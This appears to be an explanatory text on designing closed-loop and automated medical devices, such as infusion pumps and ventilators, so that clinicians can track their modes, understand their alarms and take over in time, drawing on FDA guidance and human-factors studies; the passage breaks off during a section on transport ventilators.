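# Designing automated medical devices so that clinicians understand what they are doing and can step in

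## How automated medical devices work and how clinicians lose track of them

Automated medical devices carry out part of a patient's treatment, or guide a clinician through it, without a person directing each step. Some ventilators raise and lower the oxygen in a patient's breathing gas according to a sensor on the finger. Some insulin pumps change their dose as a glucose reading changes. Other products leave the treatment to the clinician but propose a dose or show a surgeon where the tip of an instrument lies inside the sinuses. A clinician stays responsible for the patient in every case. The design problem is that this clinician does less of the treatment and so sees less of it, but still has to notice when it goes wrong and step in.

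According to *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia*, a tool runs on its user's power, while a machine adds an outside source of power under the user's direct control. A machine becomes automated when it changes what it does without direct input, to meet an objective the user has set. A syringe pump running at a fixed rate is therefore a machine, and it becomes automated when software adjusts the rate to keep blood pressure at a set target.

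### The control loop

A *closed-loop device* measures something in the patient and automatically adjusts treatment to keep that measurement at a *target*, the value or range that the clinician sets. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls this a "physiologic closed-loop controlled device". A sensor takes the measurement, and a control algorithm compares it with the target and calculates a new setting. An actuator, such as an infusion pump or a gas blender, then delivers the drug or gas. The patient's response closes the loop by changing what the sensor measures next. Other things also affect the measurement, such as a second drug, a meal or a nurse turning the patient on one side. Engineers call these *disturbances*.

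*Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Closed Loop Devices* (Wingert, Lee and Cannesson, 2021) compares closed-loop devices to a household thermostat. The comparison fits how the devices are set up, but a patient is less predictable than a room. Two people may respond quite differently to the same dose, and one person may respond differently at noon and at midnight.

The simplest algorithm is probably the proportional-integral-derivative controller, which comes from industry. With $e(t)$ for the gap between target and measurement at time $t$, it sets the infusion rate $u(t)$ as

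$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The constant $K_p$ scales the response to the present gap, $K_i$ the response to the gap accumulated so far, and $K_d$ the response to how fast the gap is changing. A controller like this needs no model of how the drug works. *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs* reports that it may swing around the target, lags behind abrupt changes and may become erratic when artefacts leave it without a measurement. It swings because a drug takes time to act, so the algorithm can keep raising the rate before the last increase has taken effect. A controller that uses a mathematical model of the drug's spread and effect can allow for this delay, and the same paper describes that design as probably safer.

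Medical equipment also contains control loops that regulate only the equipment. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* gives the example of a ventilator that holds the fraction of oxygen in the breathing gas at the level the clinician has set. The clinician can still tell from the setting how much oxygen is in the gas the patient is getting. When a physiological loop varies that fraction to keep the patient's blood oxygen steady, the setting shows only the blood oxygen target, and the clinician has to look elsewhere to see how much oxygen is being given. Target-controlled infusion, common in anaesthesia outside the United States, is similar but has no feedback from the patient. The pump calculates the drug concentration from a model of an average population, and Wingert and colleagues class it as open-loop.

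Closed-loop systems have been built for a good deal of acute medicine. On an anaesthesia machine made by GE, the anaesthetist sets the concentration of anaesthetic gas wanted at the end of each exhaled breath, and the machine adjusts delivery to match. *Closed loop control of end tidal anesthetic concentration*, a post on a clinicians' blog, compares it to an autopilot. For intravenous anaesthesia, experimental systems adjust the delivery of the drug propofol using the bispectral index, a number that a monitor computes from the brain's electrical activity. In *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements*, Leelarathna, English and colleagues (2013) gave 12 of 24 critically ill adults a system that controlled both insulin and sugar solution using a glucose sensor under the skin, with no input from nurses. The first closed-loop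 system in anaesthesia controlled blood pressure and was sold commercially, according to *Autonomous Systems in Anesthesia* by Zaouter, Joosten and colleagues (2020).

These devices are good at keeping a measurement near its target. In the pooled trials that Wingert and colleagues review, closed-loop control raised the share of time in the desired range by 17.4% over manual control for anaesthesia, 21.2% for insulin in type 1 diabetes, and about 8% for ventilation. In a feasibility study of 20 surgical patients, a controller giving norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, kept mean pressure within 5 mmHg of target for 91.6% of the operation. It is less certain that steadier readings improve patients' health. In 2020, Zaouter and colleagues could cite little evidence beyond one trial in older patients, in which automated control may have helped mental recovery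 after surgery. Both reviews were also written partly by people who build closed-loop systems, and one of them, Cannesson, discloses royalties from the technology, so their optimism about future developments warrants slight caution.

### From advice to action

Zaouter and colleagues place decision-support software and closed-loop devices at opposite ends of the range of automation. Decision-support software detects a situation and suggests a treatment for the clinician to carry out, while a closed-loop device carries out the treatment itself. Products in between propose a treatment and give it once the clinician approves. Goldman (2023) notes that people often use "autonomous" loosely to mean "automated", although automation runs along a continuum from simple to complex. Goldman cites a 1996 scheme with six levels between no automation and full automation.

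An infusion of norepinephrine shows how these levels differ. At the level of advice, software displays a higher rate and a nurse decides whether to set it. With action after confirmation, the pump displays the higher rate and applies it when the nurse presses a button. With action and override, the pump changes the rate by itself and the nurse can stop it. The dose may be the same in all three cases, but if the nurse does nothing, the rate stays the same under advice or confirmation, while under override it changes to whatever the algorithm computes, right or wrong. Moving up to override therefore prevents a missed prompt from delaying treatment, but it also allows an error the nurse misses to reach the patient.

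An override helps only if someone can use it in time. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) calls devices "autonomous" if they provide no way to intervene in time. In that sense, a device with a stop button is still autonomous in practice if nobody can reach the button before harm occurs.

One device can also have several levels of automation at once, because each decision has its own level. A closed-loop pump sets the doses, for example, while the clinician chooses the target. Zaouter and colleagues knew of no clinical system in anaesthesia that set both the doses and the target.

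### An invented pump, and names for what goes wrong

The remaining terms are easier to define using an invented pump that controls blood pressure. An arterial line, a thin tube in an artery, supplies a continuous pressure reading. A control algorithm compares the reading with a target mean pressure of 70 mmHg, and a syringe pump delivers norepinephrine. The pump has three modes. In Automatic, it changes the infusion rate to hold the target. In Hold, it keeps the last rate even if the pressure changes. In Manual, it runs at the rate the clinician enters.

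A *mode* is a state in which the device follows one set of rules for responding to events and button presses. If the pressure falls to 58 mmHg, the invented pump raises the infusion rate in Automatic but leaves it unchanged in Hold or Manual. A nurse who thinks the pump is in Automatic when it is in Hold will wait for a correction that the pump won't make. This is an example of *mode confusion*, which means believing the device is in one mode when it is in another, or not knowing what it will do in its current mode.

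An *automation surprise* is an action by the device that its user did not expect, and it can happen without anyone making a mistake. For example, a doctor gives the patient a litre of fluid, the patient's blood pressure rises, and the invented pump correctly halves the norepinephrine dose. The nurse returns to find the dose halved, and nobody remembers changing it.

Hold is also the invented pump's *fallback mode*, the mode a closed-loop device enters when a fault, such as a clot in the arterial line that flattens the signal, stops it from working normally. An automated mode's *entrance criteria* are what must be known for it to begin, and its *exit criteria* are what the device must tell the user when it ends. For Automatic to begin, the invented pump might need a clean arterial signal, the patient's weight and the strength of the drug in the syringe. When Automatic ends, the clinician needs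 at least the current infusion rate and the reason the loop stopped. *Takeover* is the passage of control from the device to the clinician, whether a nurse presses Manual or the pump drops out of Automatic on its own.

An *alarm condition* is a state that the device classifies, using rules its designers wrote, as needing a person's awareness or response. One example is a mean pressure that stays below a set limit. A *critical task* is a user task that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. For example, the norepinephrine syringe has to be changed before it runs dry because the drug's effect wears off within minutes.

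### From operator to supervisor

A nurse who adjusts norepinephrine by hand checks the blood pressure, changes the rate, and checks the pressure again to see the effect. By the end of an hour, the nurse knows that this patient needs more of the drug than at noon and reacts badly to being turned. The nurse learns this just by doing the work, but has to make a separate effort to learn it when a pump adjusts the rate. *Situation awareness* means knowing the current state of the patient and device, what that state means, and what is likely to happen next. The FDA warns manufacturers that situation awareness may decrease as the user's role changes from active to passive, and lists complacency, automation bias and loss of skill as related hazards.

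*Complacency* is watching a device less often or less carefully because one trusts it. *Automation bias* is trusting information from a machine more than it deserves, without checking it. People confuse the two, but a nurse can watch the screen closely and still show automation bias by believing what it displays. On the invented pump, a pressure transducer turns pressure in the arterial line into an electrical signal. Suppose it slips 10 cm below the level of the heart. The extra column of fluid adds about 7 mmHg to the reading, so the pump lowers the norepinephrine until the display shows the target of 70, while the true pressure settles near 63. Looking at the screen more often will not help, because the displayed pressure is exactly on target. The nurse has to check something else, such as the height of the transducer or the pressure measured by an arm cuff.

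This kind of trust is reasonable, because a device that has worked for months has given its users good evidence that watching it is mostly wasted time. A more reliable device can therefore be harder to supervise. RAPS gives the example of a self-driving car that needs a supervising driver. The car might cover 100,000 km before an accident, and by then the driver may trust it too much to take back control in time.

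Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, measured part of the effect. Twelve volunteers spent about 90 minutes watching a simplified aircraft display and judging whether each significant change by the autopilot was correct. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. After longer waits, people reacted more slowly and had visually explored the display less. Even the longest wait was far shorter than a night shift in intensive care, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size at a bedside. Each judgement also depended on the direction of the previous change, which people had to remember for longer when the wait was longer, and this may explain some of the slowing.

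When automation consistently makes the decisions, clinicians gradually lose the ability to make them and carry them out. This matters most at takeover, because a closed-loop system tends to disengage when the signal has failed or the patient has stopped responding as expected. The clinician then has to manage a difficult case with little recent practice. *Autopilots in the Operating Room* (Ruskin, Corvin and colleagues, 2020) recommends training in vigilance, managing system failures and keeping up manual skills. A ward that runs every infusion in closed loop would have to set aside time for that practice.

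Cole, Cannesson and Warner (2025), however, argue in *The Future of Anesthesia* that closed loops should, in theory, relieve clinicians of repetitive tasks and leave them more time for situation awareness and for the patient as a whole. This may well hold in an operating theatre, where the anaesthetist stays in the room with one patient. But a nurse with two patients may spend the freed time at the other bed and become more aware of that patient instead. The effect therefore probably depends on staffing as much as on psychology. The FDA acknowledges that errors of this sort are not always predictable until people use the device in realistic conditions, and recommends that manufacturers who run clinical studies record how users respond when faults occur.

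### Safe, transparent and less work

The anaesthesia researchers Kuck and Johnson say that a closed-loop anaesthesia system must be safe and transparent and must reduce the clinician's workload. These requirements conflict, most plainly over the clinician's attention.

If the invented pump recalculates its rate every ten seconds, it can make 360 adjustments in an hour. A display that announced every adjustment would make more work for the nurse than turning the dial by hand, while one that announced none would reduce the work but leave the nurse unable to follow the treatment. Zaouter and colleagues warn against a "blackbox" and want clinicians to have full transparency into how a closed loop makes its adjustments, though they add that not every anaesthetist needs that much detail, as long as those who are technically minded can examine and vet the system. Such expert review helps and adds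 no work at the bedside. But following what the pump is doing right now takes some of the nurse's attention, so designers still have to choose what to show, however much documentation they publish.

Workload and safety conflict less visibly. The device saves work by letting the clinician step back, but this also makes the clinician slower to respond on the rare occasions when something goes wrong. Measuring workload only during quiet hours makes the device look better than it is. A fair measurement includes the takeover, when the clinician has to reconstruct an hour of treatment in a minute or two.

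Safety and transparency mostly support each other, but an algorithm that holds pressure more tightly may also be harder to follow. The FDA acknowledges that design techniques differ in how well people can understand the result, and that this affects how a manufacturer can test it. An opaque controller could be safer than a transparent one while it works, but more dangerous when it stops and a clinician has to take over. A designer therefore has to put safety first, including safety during the takeover. For balancing transparency against workload, a workable rule is to direct clinicians' attention to information that would change what they do.

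### The documents a designer works to

The FDA held a public workshop on closed-loop devices in critical care on 13 and 14 October 2015, with manufacturers, clinicians and academics. CPS-VO's *FDA Public Workshop* lists the devices discussed as those for closed-loop delivery of anaesthetics, fluids and drugs that act on blood vessels, and for closed-loop ventilation. The agency drew on the workshop, and on years of dealings with companies, for its draft guidance of December 2021. RAPS's *Device companies urge FDA to refine guidance on PCLC devices* (2022) reported that manufacturers asked the agency to widen the scope to non-invasive devices and to add standards on patient hazards. The FDA published the final version on 29 September 2023.

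That guidance is not binding. The word "should" marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another route that satisfies the law. The FDA makes no specific recommendations in it on machine learning (software that derives its rules from data) and asks companies to discuss such algorithms with the agency, though the guidance does list what an application should describe, including the training process and the patients the data came from. For technical detail, the FDA points to standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO): IEC 60601-1-10 on closed-loop controllers, IEC 60601-1-8 on alarm systems and ISO 14971 on risk management. Another standard, IEC 62366-1, covers usability engineering, the process of designing and testing a device around its users' tasks and likely errors. These standards are voluntary,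 and for closed-loop controllers and alarms the FDA accepts an equivalent method, but a company that uses neither the standard nor an equivalent will have to justify its approach. In the United States, the binding requirements are in regulation, in particular the Quality Management System Regulation, in force since 2 February 2026. It incorporates by reference ISO 13485, the standard for a manufacturer's quality system, which makes that otherwise voluntary standard a legal requirement.

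## Working out what the clinician must know and how soon

Analysing the clinician's tasks before designing the screen produces a list of *information requirements*. Each requirement specifies a fact, who needs it and the latest time that person can still use it. Designers who start with the screen tend to display whatever the device already measures. But a nurse needs to know how long the drug in the syringe will last, which no sensor measures directly, and can do without many of the numbers the device has available.

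### From tasks to requirements

The usual method is a *use-related risk analysis*, a table that links each user task to the harm that could follow if someone does it wrongly or not at all. The main American reference is the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), a new edition of guidance from 2016. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), both from the agency's human factors team, show the table's columns in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*. In order, the columns cover the task, the possible use error, the hazardous situation, the harm, its severity, whether the task is critical, the measure that controls the risk, and the test of whether that measure works.

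Listing the tasks takes time. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* puts the number of steps in giving a medicine at between 80 and 200. Fiala and Maiorana want every user task in the table, including those that look harmless. With an automated device, analysts most easily leave out tasks that don't involve pressing a button. For the invented blood-pressure pump, they will list "change the syringe" but may omit "notice that Automatic has ended", although a nurse who misses it leaves the patient on a fixed dose. The FDA counts a failure to act as a use error if the manufacturer expected the user to act, the result differs from what the user expected and it could cause harm, unless device failure was the only cause.

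The analysts then ask how each task could fail. *Optimal Usability Test Procedure Generation for Medical Devices* does this by looking at perception, cognition and action. A nurse changing the norepinephrine syringe might not see the warning (perception), might see "4 mL" without working out that it means ten minutes (cognition), or might fit a syringe of the wrong strength (action). A clearer display could help with the first two, but the wrong syringe probably needs a stronger safeguard, such as a barcode check that stops the pump from starting.

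Analysts can search for failures with *failure mode and effects analysis*, which starts with the user's actions and traces them to the harm they could cause, or with *fault tree analysis*, which starts with the harm and works back to its causes. It helps to use both. On the invented pump, working back from "the patient gets no norepinephrine" leads to an empty syringe, a kinked line and a closed tap near the patient's neck. A list of what nurses do at the pump could easily miss the tap, because it isn't on the pump.

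Which tasks count as critical depends on how harm is rated. The FDA uses severity alone. *Optimal Usability Test Procedure Generation for Medical Devices* combines severity with probability and marks tasks above a set score, such as five. If the score is the product of two ratings from 1 to 5, an error with a severity of 4 and a probability of 1 scores 4, so the task is left off the list even if the error could injure someone badly. Using severity alone makes the list longer, but it seems safer for a device that nobody has used yet, because the probability of a human error is mostly a guess.

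Fiala and Maiorana show no columns for who needs to know something or by when. That may be tolerable for an ordinary device, since the user is usually standing in front of it. The user of a closed-loop device may be at another bed, so its designer should add columns for what the device must show, to whom and by what time. For the syringe, the designer would enter the minutes of drug left, the bedside nurse, and a time early enough to prepare and fit a replacement. The designer can decide on colour, position and sound later.

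The table will omit anything that the people filling it in don't think of. The FDA recommends that the team include engineers and someone with experience of using the device, and still expects tests with real users to reveal errors the team missed. Records of similar devices also help. *Usability Evaluation Ecological Validity* drew on incident reports, complaints, earlier usability studies and interviews with users of similar devices to identify eight possible errors in physicians' and nurses' tasks with a pain monitor. Three of these errors could cause serious injury or death.

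### What a nurse learns at the pump

Even a complete list of tasks can leave out what people get from doing them. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* project examined this in intensive care, using four scenarios at different levels of automation. It studied the whole clinical system rather than the pump.

*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) reports the project's 2019 interviews with 26 people: four former intensive care patients, 13 staff of one English hospital, five technology developers and four regulators. The interviews centred on a patient with diabetes and sepsis who needed insulin. In the manual version of the case, staff check about 70 pieces of information before the infusion starts, and a nurse then adjusts the rate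 as blood sugar results come in. In the automated version, barcodes replace the manual checks. In the autonomous version, the pump also chooses the protocol and uses a continuous sensor to adjust the insulin by itself.

One nurse doubted that any of this would save much time: "I don't spend ten minutes just looking at my pumps." Changing a rate takes seconds, and the nurse does it while assessing the patient. An autonomous pump would save those seconds but remove one of the nurse's reasons to be at the bedside. The same nurse pointed out that some decisions depend on how a patient looks, which no pump measures. The FDA asks manufacturers of closed-loop devices to identify this kind of difference, where accepted care relies on a full assessment of the patient and the device relies on one measurement. The invented pump measures only arterial pressure. The nurse still has to check for cold hands,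 low urine output and blood in a surgical drain, and has to know that the pump does not take them into account.

Staff also asked for alerts, continuous feedback and a manual override. They wanted to know that the pump was checking the same things they would check. These requests are useful for drawing up a first list of needs, but they are weak evidence of how people would behave. Nobody in the study had used such a pump, and nurses on a night shift may not look at the information they asked for in a half-hour interview.

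The project also used three methods of safety analysis, which the University of York calls complementary. The university bases its six recommendations on the project as a whole and does not attribute findings to individual methods, so the case for using more than one has to rest on how the methods work.

The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) breaks a task into small steps and checks each step against a list of error types. It is the closest of the three to a use-related risk analysis. An analyst using it on the invented pump would find that a nurse could skip entering the drug's strength, but would probably miss that the nurse has stopped visiting the bed, because no step has gone wrong.

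The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) could find that. It maps the activities that make up everyday work and how normal variation in one affects the others. If adjusting the rate used to prompt the clinician to look at the patient, the map shows that automating the adjustment removes that prompt. But FRAM does not rank errors by harm, so it doesn't produce a list of critical tasks. The third method, SMART, came from NHS Digital, then the IT body of the English health service, and focuses on clinical hazards and the controls against them. That suits a manufacturer who has to justify each safeguard, but there will be no safeguard against a hazard that nobody has thought of.

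For a closed-loop device, it makes sense to map the work first and then go through the tasks step by step. This fits the project's recommendation to analyse hazards at the level of the clinical pathway or system.

### Nurse, physician and technician

The FDA's list of users includes the people who install, clean and repair a device. Three groups matter most for the hypothetical pump, and they need different things from it.

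The bedside nurse needs to know which mode the pump is in, how fast it is running, and whether anything needs doing in the next few minutes. The physician chose the target pressure and may be away for hours, so the current rate alone is of little use to them. They need to see how treatment has gone since their last visit, most importantly how much drug it has taken to keep the pressure at 70 mmHg.

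The technician rarely needs information urgently, but does need details that would clutter a bedside screen. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) warn in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* that a controller tested with one delay between measurement and dose may become unsafe with a monitor and pump that pass commands more slowly. Before the device treats a patient, whoever connects the equipment therefore has to know the longest delay the manufacturer allows and be able to measure the actual delay.

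The same fact can matter to the nurse, the physician and the technician for different reasons. Suppose the hypothetical pump's rate has gone from 6 to 18 mL/h since noon. For the nurse, this means the syringe will empty three times as fast. The physician may suspect bleeding or worsening infection. If neither finds a cause in the patient, the technician may have to check whether the sensor is reading too low.

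### How closed-loop blood pressure systems fail

Norepinephrine is a *vasopressor*, a drug that raises blood pressure. Felippe and colleagues sort the failures of systems that deliver vasopressors into problems with the sensor, the algorithm and the links between devices.

Sensors fail by losing the signal or by giving a wrong one. In an early system that used an arm cuff during caesarean sections, the team had to interrupt automatic control in 7 of 60 patients because of monitoring failures, mostly when shivering disturbed the readings. A device can bridge a gap of a few seconds by reusing the last value, but over a longer gap it would dose for a pressure the patient no longer has. Slow drift is harder to catch because the pressure curve can look smooth, as it would with the slipped transducer.

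Algorithms can worsen the effects of a poor signal. One system for caesarean sections gave its drug faster when blood pressure was falling. Its typical error was 13.1%, compared with 9.5% for the simpler version without this feature, probably because the feature reacted to noise from a finger sensor. Another problem, *integral windup*, comes from the term in the controller that adds up past error. If the pump is at its maximum rate and the pressure is still low, that sum keeps growing. When the pressure recovers, the controller may continue to give too much drug until the sum has shrunk.

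The links between monitor, controller and pump also fail. Two of the studies in the review documented communication failures that delayed or blocked dose changes. The reported causes include faulty third-party drivers and mismatched protocols. The patient can also change in ways the designers did not allow for. Besides the disturbances already described, the FDA lists the effects of other closed-loop devices on the same patient.

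The review is narrative and states that studies under-report failures, so it is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often. The table lists one failure each of the sensor, the communication link, the pump and the patient's response, with the resulting requirements for the invented pump.

| Failure | What someone must know | Who | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clot flattens the arterial signal | The pump has no valid pressure reading and is holding its last rate; time of the last good reading | Nurse | As soon as the gap is too long to bridge |
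| A new rate does not reach the syringe driver | The rate the driver confirms, and that it differs from the rate requested | Nurse; technician | Nurse: before the missed change affects the pressure. Technician: before the next patient |
| The syringe is emptying | Minutes of drug left | Nurse | In time to prepare and fit a new one |
| The patient is bleeding and needs more and more drug | How far the rate has risen to hold the same pressure | Nurse; physician | While the pump can still raise the rate |

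The rate on the screen has to come from the part that moves the syringe, a requirement that a designer could easily overlook. When communication fails, a screen that takes its number from the controller will show the rate that the controller requested, and the nurse will see a dose that the patient is not getting.

Bleeding is the most deceptive case because the pump is working properly. As the patient bleeds, the pump raises the norepinephrine rate and holds the pressure at 70 mmHg, so a low-pressure alarm doesn't sound until the pump reaches its limit. A nurse adjusting the dose by hand would have noticed after the third or fourth increase. When the pump adjusts it automatically, the warning sign is a rising infusion rate rather than a falling pressure.

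How large a rise should count as a warning is a clinical question as much as a technical one. A member of the hospital's education staff gave Sujan and colleagues an example involving insulin. The planned rate was 1 to 2 mL an hour, and the regime allows 4. The pump is at 4, and after 15 minutes the blood sugar has not changed. Should the pump go to 6, 8 or 12, and when should it alert someone? Physicians would have to settle the equivalent figures for the invented pump before anyone writes the software.

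### The time budget

A requirement that arrives too late is no use, and simple arithmetic shows how late is too late. The time between the warning and the harm has to be longer than everything the staff must do in between:

$$T_{\text{harm}} > t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{reach}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

None of the terms on the right is zero. Intensive care patients can have 6 to 12 infusions running at once, according to Sujan and colleagues, so understanding a warning includes finding out which pump it came from. The time to reach the patient depends on staffing. A nurse with one patient may get there in a few seconds, but a nurse in the middle of a procedure at another bed may take minutes.

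In this example, staff need 12 minutes to replace the emptying syringe on the invented pump: two to notice the warning, one to understand it, three to reach the bed, and six to prepare and fit a new syringe. The pump gives its warning when 4 mL is left, which lasts 20 minutes at 12 mL/h and leaves staff eight minutes to spare. If the patient's pressure drops and the controller doubles the rate to 24 mL/h, the same 4 mL lasts ten minutes, and the syringe runs dry two minutes before the new one is in place.

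| Infusion rate | How long 4 mL lasts | Volume left when 12 minutes remain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 mL/h | 40 minutes | 1.2 mL |
| 12 mL/h | 20 minutes | 2.4 mL |
| 24 mL/h | 10 minutes | 4.8 mL |

No single volume threshold works for all these rates. A threshold of 4.8 mL would be safe at 24 mL/h, but at 6 mL/h it would alert the nurse 48 minutes before the syringe runs out, and people learn to put off warnings that come so early. Volume is a fair substitute for time on a pump that runs at a constant rate, but a closed-loop pump changes its own rate. It speeds up when the patient is getting worse, which is also when the staff are busiest and an empty syringe does the most damage. The warning therefore has to depend on the time left (the remaining volume divided by the rate), and the pump has to recalculate it whenever the rate changes.

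Even this warning can come too late if the rate rises. Suppose the pump is set to warn when 12 minutes remain, and it is running at 12 mL/h with 13 minutes left. If the rate now doubles, the time left falls to six and a half minutes. The pump warns immediately, but too late for a nurse to finish the change. To prevent this, the pump can calculate the time left from the highest rate it might reach before the nurse finishes the change. If its software limits any increase during that time to a doubling, the pump should warn when 24 minutes remain at the present rate. The drawback is that the warning comes earlier than necessary when the rate doesn't double. How urgent this early warning should sound is a question of alarm design.

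The 12 minutes are an assumption, and few published measurements could replace it. Felippe and colleagues report that clinicians adjusting vasopressors by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond after blood pressure falls too low, and that a change in norepinephrine rate takes three to five minutes to work. A patient's pressure could therefore stay low for five to seven minutes or longer, so when avoiding harm depends on the pressure recovering, the budget must also include the time the drug takes to act. This is a good reason to warn the nurse when the arterial signal fails, without waiting for signs of low pressure in the patient.

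The two-minute figure comes from manual treatment and may not apply to a nurse supervising a pump. An alarm could make the response faster, but a nurse who has not touched the infusion for hours could be slower, as the volunteers watching an autopilot were after long waits. Studies of closed-loop vasopressor systems could answer this question, but Felippe and colleagues found that they often describe takeover times and alarm handling only in words. A manufacturer will probably have to time real staff on real wards, including at night, and then plan for the slow responses, because allowing only the median response time would make half of all syringe changes too late.

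## Designing modes that clinicians can tell apart

A nurse can reach the bed in time and still do the wrong thing if the pump is not in the mode the nurse thinks it is. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) defines a *mode error* as an action that suits one mode when the device is in another. The error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently in different modes. Designers can't do much about a tired nurse or a noisy ward, but they decide how many modes a device has and how easily people can tell them apart.

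### How mode confusion arises

Woods and colleagues use an alarm clock to show how a new mode changes the errors people make. Someone setting an alarm on a clock with hands may be a few minutes off. A digital alarm can be set to the exact minute, but a person who mixes up a.m. and p.m. will be twelve hours off.

Modes are easy to add in software, and a small device is hard to build without them. Harrison, Masci and colleagues analysed the Alaris GP, a commercial infusion pump, in *Verification of User Interface Software* (2016). The pump's up and down keys change the infusion rate, the volume or the time, or move through a menu, depending on the mode. Without modes, the pump would need more keys and a bigger screen. Woods and colleagues add that designers short of time may build in flexibility for every purpose and leave trainers and users to make it work.

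Users can confuse each new mode with every existing one, so the number of possible confusions grows faster than the number of modes. A device with $n$ modes has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to confuse, which is 3 pairs for three modes and 45 for ten. Most of those pairs are probably harmless, but someone has to find the ones that aren't. Extra modes may also go unused when they would help most. Woods and colleagues describe airliner computers that gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. In busy periods, pilots lost track of what the computers were doing, sometimes because a mode had changed automatically, and tended to switch to simpler, more direct controls.

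When a button does different things in different modes, a clinician who is wrong about the mode can take the wrong action. Suppose the up arrow on the invented pump raises the target by 1 mmHg in Automatic, raises the rate by 1 mL/h in Manual and does nothing in Hold. A nurse who thinks the pump is in Manual and presses the arrow five times to give more drug will instead raise the target by 5 mmHg if the pump is in Automatic, and change nothing if it is in Hold. If the three screens look similar, the nurse may not discover the mistake until she sees how the patient's blood pressure responds.

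Habit can cause the same trouble even when the user is sure of the mode. Anaesthesia machines differ enough that a clinician used to one may start the power-off sequence on another while trying to silence its alarms. The movement is correct for the familiar machine, and practice on that machine makes it more automatic.

### Field studies of pumps and monitors

Obradovich and Woods (1996), in *Users as designers*, studied an infusion pump that women with high-risk pregnancies used at home to delay early labour. They interviewed the nurses who supervised the treatment and tested how the pump behaved under different conditions. The pump's operating modes for different kinds of treatment looked so similar that people made mode errors. The study also found arbitrary sequences of key presses, ambiguous alarms and poor feedback about what the pump was doing.

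In *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, Cook and Woods (1996) studied the introduction of a new integrated patient monitor in heart and chest surgery. Over 22 procedures, they found that the extra work of operating the monitor tended to concentrate at the busiest moments. According to *Medical devices can be too complex*, a short account of this study and another of a home pump, neither device clearly displayed which mode it was in.

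Clinicians in both studies worked around the problems. The nurses developed routines to protect themselves from the pump's traps, and the anaesthetists changed both the monitor's set-up and how they worked. These adaptations probably prevented harm, but they also hide a poor design from its maker, who may hear few complaints and see few incidents. A routine may also fail when a new nurse hasn't learned it.

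Nemeth, Conran and colleagues trace one overdose step by step in *How Infusion Device Interface Design Contributes to Adverse Events* (2004). A trainee anaesthetist was setting up a two-syringe pump to give the sedative dexmedetomidine at 4 micrograms per kilogram per hour. The drug was not in the pump's library, so the trainee planned to use the entry for sufentanil, which has similar settings. The supervising anaesthetist thought it safer to program dexmedetomidine explicitly, because other staff might otherwise think sufentanil was running. The pump had no "clear" function, so the trainee switched it off to erase the program, as one would with other syringe pumps in the hospital, and expected the units to stay the same. The trainee then entered the patient's weight in the drug-calculation mode. This mode set the units to micrograms per kilogram per *minute* without notifying the user,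 and the patient began to receive 60 times the intended dose. The supervisor noticed a slow heart rate and a nearly empty syringe, and the two of them reversed the overdose.

Each step was reasonable given what the trainee knew, and the supervisor's intervention was a safety measure. Nemeth and colleagues report that when the FDA receives reports of such events, manufacturers typically reply that the device performed as designed and blame human error. The pump probably did perform as designed, but the design allowed a change of mode to change what the number 4 meant.

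Experience doesn't seem to protect clinicians much from confusion. In *Lost in menuspace* (2004), Nunnally, Nemeth and colleagues had experienced staff at a large teaching hospital program infusion pumps, and found in early results that practice did not make people more proficient. They suggest that complicated menus prevent users from forming a reliable *mental model*, or working idea of how the device behaves. In *The Safety of Medical Devices* (2011), Nemeth writes that both junior and experienced clinicians routinely get lost in the menus. This weakens the case for relying on training, at least where training consists mostly of using the device.

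### What nurses believe about a pump they know

In *How external and internal resources influence user action*, Iacovides, Blandford and colleagues (2016) studied these mental models directly. They interviewed 17 nurses at one British hospital who all regularly used the same model of pump. In a second session, 14 of the nurses programmed a training pump while explaining each step as if to a new colleague.

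The hospital had standardised its pumps, but the technical department had configured them differently for different wards. On most wards, the "BOL" button *primed* the line, filling the tubing with fluid to drive out air before it was connected to a patient. In intensive care, the same button gave the patient a *bolus*, a large dose delivered quickly. The pump does nearly the same thing in both cases, pushing fluid through quickly, but the fluid should reach the patient only in the second. An intensive care nurse told the researchers that the unit deliberately kept the two ideas apart. A nurse who moved there from another ward could still expect the button to prime the line, because the pump looks exactly the same. A hospital that buys one model of pump for every ward therefore also has to configure the buttons consistently.

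Two nurses also misunderstood how volume, time and rate are related. One meant to give fluid at 20 mL an hour for the first 15 minutes, which comes to 5 mL. She entered 20 mL as the volume and 15 minutes as the time, so the pump calculated a rate of 80 mL an hour, and she didn't notice until an interviewer pointed it out. A patient would have received four times the intended amount. The error has a similar cause to mode confusion, because the meaning of a number depends on the label next to it. But it isn't strictly mode confusion, since she knew which screen she was on, and a designer who checks only the modes would miss it.

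The study is small and took place in a training room rather than on a ward. One of the two nurses had just finished a night shift, and the other was demonstrating an infusion she didn't routinely give. The interviews are good evidence that trained staff have such misunderstandings, but a manufacturer can't use them to estimate how often to expect them.

### Four ventilators, four vocabularies

Schmutz, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative and quantitative evaluation of the usability of transport ventilators*, measured how usability differed between makers. They asked 34 trainee anaesthetists to do the same 20 tasks on four ventilators used for moving patients, while eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked. Trainees failed a task if they needed help more than three times or took longer than 240 seconds.

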